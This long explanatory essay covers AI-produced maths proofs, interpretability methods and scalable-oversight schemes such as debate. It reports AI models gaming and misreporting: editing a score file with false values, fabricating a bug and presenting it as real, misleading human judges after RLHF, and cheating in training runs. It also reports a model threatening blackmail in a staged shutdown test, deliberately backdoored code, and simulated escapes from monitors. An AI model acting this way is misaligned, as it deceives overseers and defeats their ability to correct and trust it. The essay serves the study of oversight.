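Formalisation used to be too slow for everyday use, but AI has changed that. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the company said it took 88 hours to find the solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it. Hales's project took more than a decade. The two proofs are different, but if checking has become that fast, people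 may soon be able to verify many results that nobody has read.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. One manuscript claims to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros in a region where the Riemann hypothesis predicts none. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who proved this would instantly win a Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

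Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI's repository listed Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results. The rest depend on human readers to check them. Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements and assumptions. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's account that its own audit found the problems, whereas Infobae, drawing on Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but people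 had read too few of the manuscripts closely for this to be a reliable estimate of the error rate. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about results without Lean proofs.

Mathematicians have disagreed about how readable the manuscripts are. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have put it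 "straight into the bin". Other researchers found nonsensical explanations and results that people had already proved, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*.

A manuscript may be unreadable because the model explained an ordinary idea badly, rather than because the idea is beyond human understanding. A better draft would then solve the problem. Fakti reports that OpenAI plans better explanations in future releases and workshops to help people understand the results. Secrecy also makes the work harder to understand, since OpenAI released neither the model's name nor its prompts, although its outside advisers had recommended releasing both.

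The amount of material makes checking difficult even if every page is clear. OpenAI said the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro. If a specialist needed two weeks to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take one person about 28 years. Mathematicians can divide the work, but many of the problems have only a few experts. This is good evidence for the weak claim that people cannot keep up in the time available. It doesn't yet support the strong claim, because nobody has shown that any of the proofs would be too hard for experts to understand with years of work.

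Some mathematicians also fear that even correct solutions will be of limited use. Tom's Hardware reports doubts that people can build on solutions when they don't know how the model reached them. Work on a hard problem often produces methods that others can use elsewhere. A bare yes or no from the model would settle whether a conjecture is true but wouldn't provide these methods. A badly written proof might contain them, but people would have to study it to find out, because a Lean check only verifies that the proof is correct.

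### Work without a clear standard

People could learn from machines in these fields partly because good answers were easy to tell from bad ones. In chess and Go, a program can play a position thousands of times and count the wins. Schut and colleagues could mark a grandmaster's answers against AlphaZero's, and Shin and colleagues could grade millions of human moves automatically. In mathematics, a proof assistant can reject an invalid step whether a person or a machine wrote it.

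A company that takes an AI system's advice to enter a new market has no such test. It finds out years later whether the business succeeded, and by then competitors, prices and luck have affected the result. It also can't go back and try the alternative. People may disagree about what counts as success, as they do about whether a hiring decision was fair. Managers who see better results after following a system's advice can't easily tell whether the system was right, and they have no large set of examples marked right or wrong to learn from.

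Go players also had time to learn from the programs. The rules stayed the same, the programs were always available, and a professional who failed to understand one lost only a game. In most jobs, the tasks change, mistakes have real consequences, and a worker may face a new and stronger model before she has learned much from the last one. Software comes closest to the conditions that helped in games and proofs, because programmers can run code against tests. But code that passes may still not do what the customer wanted, much as a Lean proof can prove a statement other than the one intended.

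## How much of a model's internal workings and reasoning can researchers read?

When nobody can test whether an AI system's advice was good, it would help to know how the system arrived at it. Researchers can study the model's internal computation, which is a complete record but consists of billions of numbers. They can also read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes in ordinary language, though this may be an incomplete or inaccurate account of the computation.

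### Turning numbers into concepts

Superposition can let a network represent more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a toy network with two neurons represents "dog" by the activity levels (1, 0), "tax" by (−0.5, 0.87) and "rain" by (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron reacts to all three concepts, but someone who knows the three directions can tell which one is present. This works only when few concepts are active at once. If all three are active, their levels add up to (0, 0), the same as when none are.

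Researchers recover the directions in a real network with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. It takes h, the list of activity levels at some point in the network, and approximates it as a sum:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, and each a measures how strongly that direction is active. Training adjusts the directions to keep both the error and the total of the a's small, which pushes most of the a's to zero. The resulting list of directions, called a sparse dictionary, can have many more entries than the network has neurons. Each entry is a candidate feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate it most.

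Some features are subtle, such as one Amodei mentions for genres of music that express discontent. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down and see how the model's output changes. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one Claude model, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Experiments like this give better evidence than the AlphaZero probes did, because they show that the feature affects the output. But a dictionary of features doesn't show how the model combines them to reach an answer.

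### Following one answer through a model

By early 2025 researchers could trace step by step how a model produced some of its answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, by building a replacement model that imitates it. The replacement uses 30 million features instead of neurons for part of the computation. For each prompt, software graphs which features raised or lowered which others on the way to the next word, leaving out weak connections.

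One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut resembling memorisation alongside the two-step inference.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals. Swapping the Texas features for California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, made it answer "Sacramento". Predicting what a change will do is a good sign of understanding, at least for this one answer. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, describes more tools for checking such graphs.

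Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. Even a successful graph captures only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work, so the figure doesn't mean that they understood a quarter of the model. The method also can't explain why the model draws on particular earlier words, because it takes the attention step, which selects those words, as given.

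A medical example shows what a partial explanation looks like. The researchers described a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and asked the model to suggest one more question for him. It suggested asking about chest pain, which helps to tell heart failure from a sudden blockage. The graph contained features for both conditions, but those for the blockage received only weak input from the man's symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether the model was weighing the two diagnoses against each other. A doctor who saw this graph would know which ideas were involved, but not whether the reasoning was sound.

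### Words that a model has not written

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published a method that is much cheaper to use. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later in the text. Their tool is the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ they calculated

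J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the list of numbers at layer ℓ, and h_final is the list at the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. J records how a small change at layer ℓ usually affects the last layer. The researchers averaged over a thousand text samples because a pattern might lead to a word in one sentence by coincidence. To read a layer, they multiply its numbers by J and then apply the model's final step, which gives every word a score. The highest-scoring words form a readable list.

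For example, they gave a model the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The list contained "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated middle step, swaps like this produced the matching answer 70% of the time in two larger Claude models and 54% in a smaller one. A model also calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out the steps, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers.

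The lens can also pick up things that matter for safety. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The testers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file that held the score. As it typed the false values, the word "manipulation" appeared in the lens's output.

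In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was placed in a staged scenario where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens while it read the emails. When researchers suppressed the patterns for words like these, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. Supervisors who saw only its answers could not have found this out.

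### What the lens leaves unread

Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns that the lens reads the J-space. About 25 of these patterns are active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity, but they can affect its answers more than that share suggests. In one experiment, the researchers split the pattern for an unstated middle step, such as a country, into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. Swapping the part inside changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the part outside, and only 6% when the researchers kept the outside change from spreading into the J-space.

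Other abilities bypass the J-space. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish, so it still had information about the language that the swap didn't change. The model could also break lines of text at the right width without any number for the width appearing in the lens, although the numbers did appear when someone asked about the width.

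The lens also has more ordinary gaps. It can identify only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model) shows up as two separate words. It lists words without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. It shows almost nothing in roughly the first third of the layers, and some lists from later layers make no sense to the researchers. They also can't predict which tasks will use the J-space. A well-practised behaviour might run without it, as happened with the Spanish passage, so they decline to claim that monitoring it would be enough to catch a harmful plan.

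Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced Anthropic's main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. He writes in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) that he expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also expects many false alarms and doesn't expect it to flag everything important reliably. He says basically no existing interpretability technique does. *J-Space*, a tutorial, also repeats a small example on an open model. Outside replication matters because Anthropic was studying its own products, but success on one other model doesn't show that every detail carries over.

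### Is interpretability keeping up?

In April 2025 Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He wanted something like a brain scan for AI that would have a high chance of finding problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on having it within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's more ambitious target was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

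Some critics think interpretability researchers have chosen the wrong goal. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that more than a decade of research gives reason to doubt the attempt to explain models in terms of their internal mechanisms, though it grants that wanting such an explanation is natural. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a related objection, that faithful explanations have to become more complex as systems do. It argues that dismissing the whole field is ill-considered and that people should assess the field's claims one at a time.

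The objection about complexity is strongest against a complete account of a model. An explanation of one answer, such as "spider, therefore eight", can stay short even if the model grows. Such explanations have also become much easier to get. A graph took hours to interpret, while the Jacobian lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer, and Nanda found that about ten short texts are enough to set it up. Anthropic's researchers suggest running it over many transcripts to pick out those that people should review, which would help with the volume of material.

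Progress towards ruling problems out has been much slower. In an exercise that Amodei describes, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. But the teams knew that the model had a flaw. Somebody deciding whether to release a new model needs to know whether it is safe when a search finds nothing, and with current tools that result could equally mean that the problem is in the part they can't read. On this evidence, Anthropic's goal for 2027 looks hard to reach, because it requires reliability and the best available methods still only produce leads to investigate.

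### Why written reasoning is informative

A standard language model sends each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps in a row it can carry out before producing the next word. It can do a short calculation within that limit, but for anything longer it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as most people need paper for long division. Gurnee and colleagues point out that such a model has no other way to extend its deliberation.

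They also have some evidence that the model relies on the steps it writes out. In one set of tests, they removed the ten most active J-space patterns at every position in the text, over a range of layers. The model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but at the strongest setting its score on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero. Its score on school-style maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. They interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold internally.

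So the harder the problem, the more of its solution a chain of thought should contain. This helps supervisors, because a plan complicated enough to do serious damage might also be too complicated for a model to work out without writing it down. But simple decisions may not appear in the chain of thought. The experiments with spiders and arithmetic show that a model can take two or three steps without writing any of them, and choosing to alter a score file may not need more than that.

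A chain of thought may also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect the computation that produced the answer. Researchers can test this without examining the model's internals by asking a question twice, once with a hint added. If the hint changes the answer but isn't mentioned in the chain of thought, the chain of thought is missing something that affected the answer.

Researchers can test written reasoning more directly with tools that look inside the model. In one case that Lindsey and colleagues traced, the model had a target answer before it finished its written working. It worked backwards from that answer and made up a value for an intermediate step that would lead to it, but a reader would have seen an ordinary calculation. Lindsey and colleagues say that written reasoning often misrepresents the internal process, and they doubt that doctors should rely on it. Their traced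 case shows that such misrepresentation can happen, but one case can't show how often it does, and this one comes from a small model released in 2024.

OpenAI reported lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, which shows that newer models are not necessarily easier to read. Because monitorability can change between models, developers have to measure it for each new one and can't treat it as a permanent safeguard.

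### Reasoning without text

Developers could also build models that don't need to write their reasoning down. A model could feed the whole list of numbers from its last layer back into its earlier layers, instead of turning those numbers into a word and starting again from that word. The looped Transformers that alarmed some safety experts are one way to add reasoning steps without adding text.

Reasoning in internal vectors (lists of numbers) is attractive because they can carry far more information than words. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 entries conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. A vector of 5,000 numbers with 16 bits each could hold up to 80,000 bits. A model wouldn't use all of that capacity, but it could pass on half-formed comparisons and degrees of doubt that don't fit into a single word. Standard models can already look back at vectors from earlier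 in the text, but each layer can use only what lower layers computed there, so results from the top of the network can return to the bottom only as text.

If that restriction were removed, supervisors would lose the record they now read. They would have to depend on interpretability methods that explain some cases well and others hardly at all.

It is unclear how well those methods would transfer to a model that mostly passes vectors to itself. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model's internal workspace may consist of word-like patterns because the model has to express its results in words, or because most of its input is words. They predict that models able to generate images might develop a visual part of the workspace. If they are right, the intermediate results of a model that mostly passes vectors to itself might be less likely to stay in a form that matches words. Researchers who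 use the Jacobian lens to look for words could then find less. Such reasoning might still be possible to understand, but researchers would probably have to redo a lot of work while supervisors had nothing to read.

### Asking models to explain themselves

A model's explanation of its own reasoning can be false, as Claude's was when it described how it added 36 and 59. This is a problem for the more optimistic view that people don't need to read a model's internal numbers because models can explain themselves or one another. On that view, a model that can explain tax law should also be able to explain why it recommended a deduction, but it is hard to check whether the explanation is true.

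People also invent false accounts of their own mental processes in many situations, as the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache note in their commentary on the J-space. They suspect that language models have a similar split between what the models can report and what they do, but say nobody has documented it well enough yet.

The swap experiments support part of this idea. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to think of a sport and then name it. When they replaced the internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model said it had been thinking of rugby. They then split each item's full internal representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and repeated the test with each part. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. They also planted a concept,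 such as lightning, in the model and asked what, if anything, it had noticed. The model named the planted concept in most trials.

Models can accurately report some of what is happening inside them. A model's report of which country it is reasoning about may deserve some trust, but its report of how it does arithmetic or keeps its lines the same length may be a guess based on how people do these things. Users can't tell from the wording which kind they are getting.

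Training can also teach a model to withhold an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to seek high scores from a flawed scoring program, which favoured, for instance, poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The training penalised any mention of these biases, so the model did not disclose them when asked. Yet one feature representing the biases was active in all 100 short conversations tested, and in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. Suppressing the related features cut the chance that the model would begin an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. Examining the model's internal workings revealed what questioning it did not, though the researchers already knew what kind of goal they were looking for.

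AI systems can also help interpret other models. Anthropic already uses one to label features, since people could never label 30 million by hand. Other methods describe what a set of internal numbers represents in whole sentences, which can express relations that a list of words can't. Gurnee and colleagues warn that these methods require more resources and carry a greater risk of invented descriptions. Having one model explain another also means people must trust a second opaque system. One proposal for dealing with that is to have models debate each other.

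Training a model to explain itself may change how it behaves. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to reflect on the relevant ethical principles when interrupted during a task. They then tested it without interruption on 27 cases in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one itself. They asked for a progress report and scored it from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it. When they suppressed internal patterns for words such as "honest" and "ethical", the average rose to 0.22.

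This is good evidence that what a model is ready to say is somewhat connected to how it acts. It is weaker evidence that the model's explanations are accurate, because training rewarded reflections that fitted a set of written principles, whether or not they described the model's actual computation. An explanation becomes more credible when it predicts something researchers can check. If a model says it refused a loan because of the applicant's income, researchers can change the income, or suppress the model's internal pattern for it, and see whether the decision changes.

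## Can people check work they could not have produced?

People don't need to know how a model found an answer if they can check the answer itself. Some answers take a long search to find but almost no effort to check. For example, a person who factors 8,633 by dividing it by each prime number in turn will succeed on the 24th try, with 89. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 89 × 97. If most valuable work were like this, people could supervise AI systems that were far better than they are at finding answers.

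### Hard to find, easy to check

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the length of the problem, n. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. Searching through every possibility often takes about 2^n steps. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, which a laptop can handle in a moment, while 2^n is a 31-digit number.

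*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares two ways of training AI with two classes of yes-or-no questions. In the first, a person who can do a task demonstrates it for a model to copy. This corresponds to P, the class of questions that a polynomial-time method can answer. In the second, a person judges the model's attempts. Someone who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still recognise a good one, so the robot can try things and learn from that person's judgments. This corresponds to NP, the class of questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time method can check.

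However, problems in NP are only guaranteed to have short proofs for "yes" answers. If an AI planner finds a delivery route shorter than 500 km, the route itself is the proof. If it reports that no such route exists, there may be no short proof that it is right. Similarly, one failed test proves that a program has a bug, but a thousand passed tests don't prove that it has none.

### A weak judge and a strong prover

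A judge can check more if she can ask questions. Suppose a colour-blind judge has two balls that look identical to her, and a man with normal sight says that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. He can always tell if the colours differ, but otherwise he can only guess. If he answers correctly 20 times in a row, she can be almost certain that the colours differ, because the chance of guessing right that many times is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

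Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. In 1990 Adi Shamir showed that a polynomial-time judge who can toss coins and question a single untrusted prover can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves if both sides play perfectly. Most researchers think PSPACE is much larger than NP.

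Shamir's method needs a question stated in exact mathematical terms, so it doesn't help a judge decide whether a business plan is sound.

### Two AI systems argue

Debate is an attempt to get the same benefit in ordinary language, with an opponent doing the work of the coin tosses. Irving and colleagues describe it as a game:

1. Two equally capable AI systems, A and B, see a question and each give an answer.
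2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most useful true information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so both systems learn to win more often.

In their example, the judge asks where to go on holiday. A suggests Alaska and B suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. A points out that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and B replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument until it reaches a point she can settle, without ever seeing a full list of reasons for and against each place.

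The mathematical version replaces the person with a polynomial-time program H. It asks whether

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes

Here q is the question, A chooses x₀, x₂ and so on, and B chooses the replies. A debate with one statement from A can solve any problem in NP, and one with a polynomial number of statements can solve any problem in PSPACE. For each of these problems, there is a polynomial-time judge that gets the right answer if both sides play perfectly.

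Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose A claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. A has to say how many are in each half, and claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The lower half is correct, so B challenges the upper half. A then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and B challenges 12 to 15. Next, A claims that each of the pairs 12–13 and 14–15 contains one prime. B challenges the second pair, and A has to claim that 14 or 15 is prime. The judge has only added small numbers and can see the claim is false. Each round halves the range, so a false count of the primes up to a billion would take about 30 rounds to expose.

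They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels.

The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say people have to test this assumption for each kind of question. The judge must also decide the final narrow point correctly, even if the truth contradicts what she already believes. The debaters must be evenly matched. They must also compete, because if they cooperated, they could agree on a lie and the judge would hear no objection.

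### Arguments too costly to refute

The 2018 theorem also assumes that an honest debater has enormous computing power. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Barnes and Christiano tested debate in 2020 with people arguing about simple but counterintuitive physics questions. They found a problem they called obfuscated arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes how the debater on the wrong side could build a long, complicated argument that the other could not answer briefly.

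For example, suppose a dishonest debater splits a false claim into 100 technical subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The honest debater knows there is an error but has to challenge one subclaim. If it picks at random, it loses 99 times in 100.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large program, that would mean explaining how and why every piece of it works.

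Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, found a way to keep the argument short:

1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

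The estimator no longer has to find the error. In the example, it could give each of the 100 subclaims a 99% chance of being true. If the subclaims were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be 0.99^100, or about 37%, which is enough to cast doubt on the conclusion. The prover can't show that any single estimate is wrong, because it can't locate the error either.

An honest prover whose argument needed all 100 subclaims would have trouble for the same reason. The prover therefore needs an argument whose conclusion still holds when the probabilities change slightly, a condition Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. A program with many overlapping tests can meet this condition because no single test has to be decisive. The method rejects true claims that have only fragile arguments, so people would lose some correct work in exchange for safety. The first version of the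 theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly, a mistake three of the researchers later found and corrected.

### Work that gives a judge too little to go on

All these methods end with a question that someone can answer now. A debate can't show in advance how a merger will turn out, but it can help people check whether the plan's figures are right and whether the planner has left out a known risk.

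People may predict results badly even when they know the field. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience predicted the results of 50 A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different users and compares the responses. They were right 48.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, and their confident predictions were no better. A majority vote got 24 of the 50 right. An A/B test usually produces a result within weeks, so these practitioners had far more feedback to learn from than someone who plans a merger.

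A debate also can't settle what counts as success. It could establish whether a job applicant's CV is accurate, but if one manager values experience and another values potential, they may pick different winners without either being wrong. Training the system on their verdicts would teach it to satisfy whichever managers the company chose as judges.

Errors can also compound when each is too small to object to. Suppose a ten-year sales forecast multiplies ten yearly growth factors, and each is 5% too high. Nobody could show that any one of them is unreasonable, but 1.05^10 is about 1.63, so the forecast is about 63% too high. Irving and colleagues describe this weakness in debates about simulations with random events. A dishonest debater could choose the outcomes of those events so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. An opponent could reply that the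 errors all point the same way, but the judge would then have to weigh the whole pattern instead of one narrow point.

### When training rewards approval

In 2023, OpenAI researchers studied whether weak supervision could be enough without using debate. They called the idea weak-to-strong generalization. *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines the question as whether a strong model can surpass its weaker supervisor after training on the supervisor's labels. The weak model represents people, and the strong model represents a future system more capable than they are.

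This could work if the strong model already has the ability and the labels mainly show it which task to do. If the supervisor mislabels one film review in ten at random, the mistakes have no pattern, so the simplest rule that fits the labels is still the right one. But if the supervisor mislabels every sarcastic review, the strong model can learn that mistake too. Irving and colleagues likewise say that learning from examples in general can correct a teacher's errors only if those errors are unsystematic.

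Human mistakes often have a pattern, and training can exploit it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly.

Researchers asked 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each answer. They also asked ten students with programming experience to judge programs, with ten minutes for each program, and the students could write tests and run the code. In one version of the reading task, the reward model was trained on judgments of similar answers, and in the other it was trained on general preferences between chatbots. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) barely changed how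 often the models were right, but people made more mistakes in judging them.

| Task | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Each reading question had two possible answers, so with the task-specific reward people did worse than they would have by guessing at random. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because the students mostly wrote simple tests themselves. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a student wrote.

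Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often. These were small models by today's standards, and people with hours instead of minutes might have caught more errors. But a developer who judged the models by human approval would have thought they were improving.

### Do debates help human judges?

In early tests, debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but gave no consistent benefit otherwise. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people without expertise in the topics for the largest recent test with human judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

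Each participant saw two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and picked the one they thought was true. In the main condition, they then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three short turns each, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

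In the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A comparison group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, whether right or wrong. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. So the debates corrected some false beliefs. But judging from the percentages, the debate group had only about 90 people. That gives a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the final 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

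A vote among several participants, weighted by confidence, helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not help. Individual judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only 27.6% of judgments were that confident. These results suggest that people could act on the most confident judgments and investigate the rest, though a 25% error rate is far too high for approving anything dangerous.

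### As the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as AI systems improve. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, they had language models play four games in which an overseer, the Guard, tries to stop an opponent, the Houdini. They rated each model in each role and compared those ratings with the model's general Elo rating, which is based on which of two chatbots' answers people prefer. People would prefer the answer of a model with a general Elo rating 400 points higher about ten times in eleven.

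They then considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Five steps that each succeed 90% of the time would give 0.9⁵, or 59%. More steps make each gap smaller but add another chance to fail. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game. With 400 points between the first overseer and the final system, they estimated these chances of success:

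- *Mafia*, in which five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy: 13.5%.
- *Debate*, in which the judge has to pick the honest side: 51.7%.
- *Backdoor code*, in which the overseer looks for a flaw deliberately hidden in a program: 10.0%.
- *Wargames*, in which a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI system from escaping: 9.4%.

Debate looks best, but a judge who picked at random would score 50%. The estimates fall further as the final system gets stronger.

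The games differ in who benefits from extra capability, which matters for designing oversight. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing because their opponents improved as well. In the backdoor game, extra capability helped attackers more than overseers, but the stronger attackers mainly wrote more backdoors that worked, and those backdoors were no harder to spot.

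The percentages show that oversight that works today could fail later even if the overseer gets no worse. They are not forecasts for real systems, because all the players were AI models acting on instructions, many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and the chains are calculations from single games.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

AI checkers let people check more work when they reduce a big question to one that a person can settle quickly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an AI system that writes a large change to a program while another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value. The two systems trace their disagreement to one library, and then to whether its documentation matches the version in use. A person can look that up without reading the rest of the code. She can confirm the bug herself even if she distrusts the reviewer.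 A report of no problems is harder to use because it gives her nothing to confirm.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used tasks that a computer could score. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train other models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour, got a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

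The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people worked on. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the AI score was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. In an early test of a weaker model improving a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

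People still chose the problems and the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues say the results may not carry over to research that's hard to supervise. A monitoring system also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The monitor and the agents both used Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor might have missed tricks that this model would not classify as cheating.

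### When two checks count as one

Suppose a company has 1,000 faulty pieces of work, and each of two AI checkers misses 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, the first checker lets 100 through and the second catches 90 of those, so 10 get past both.

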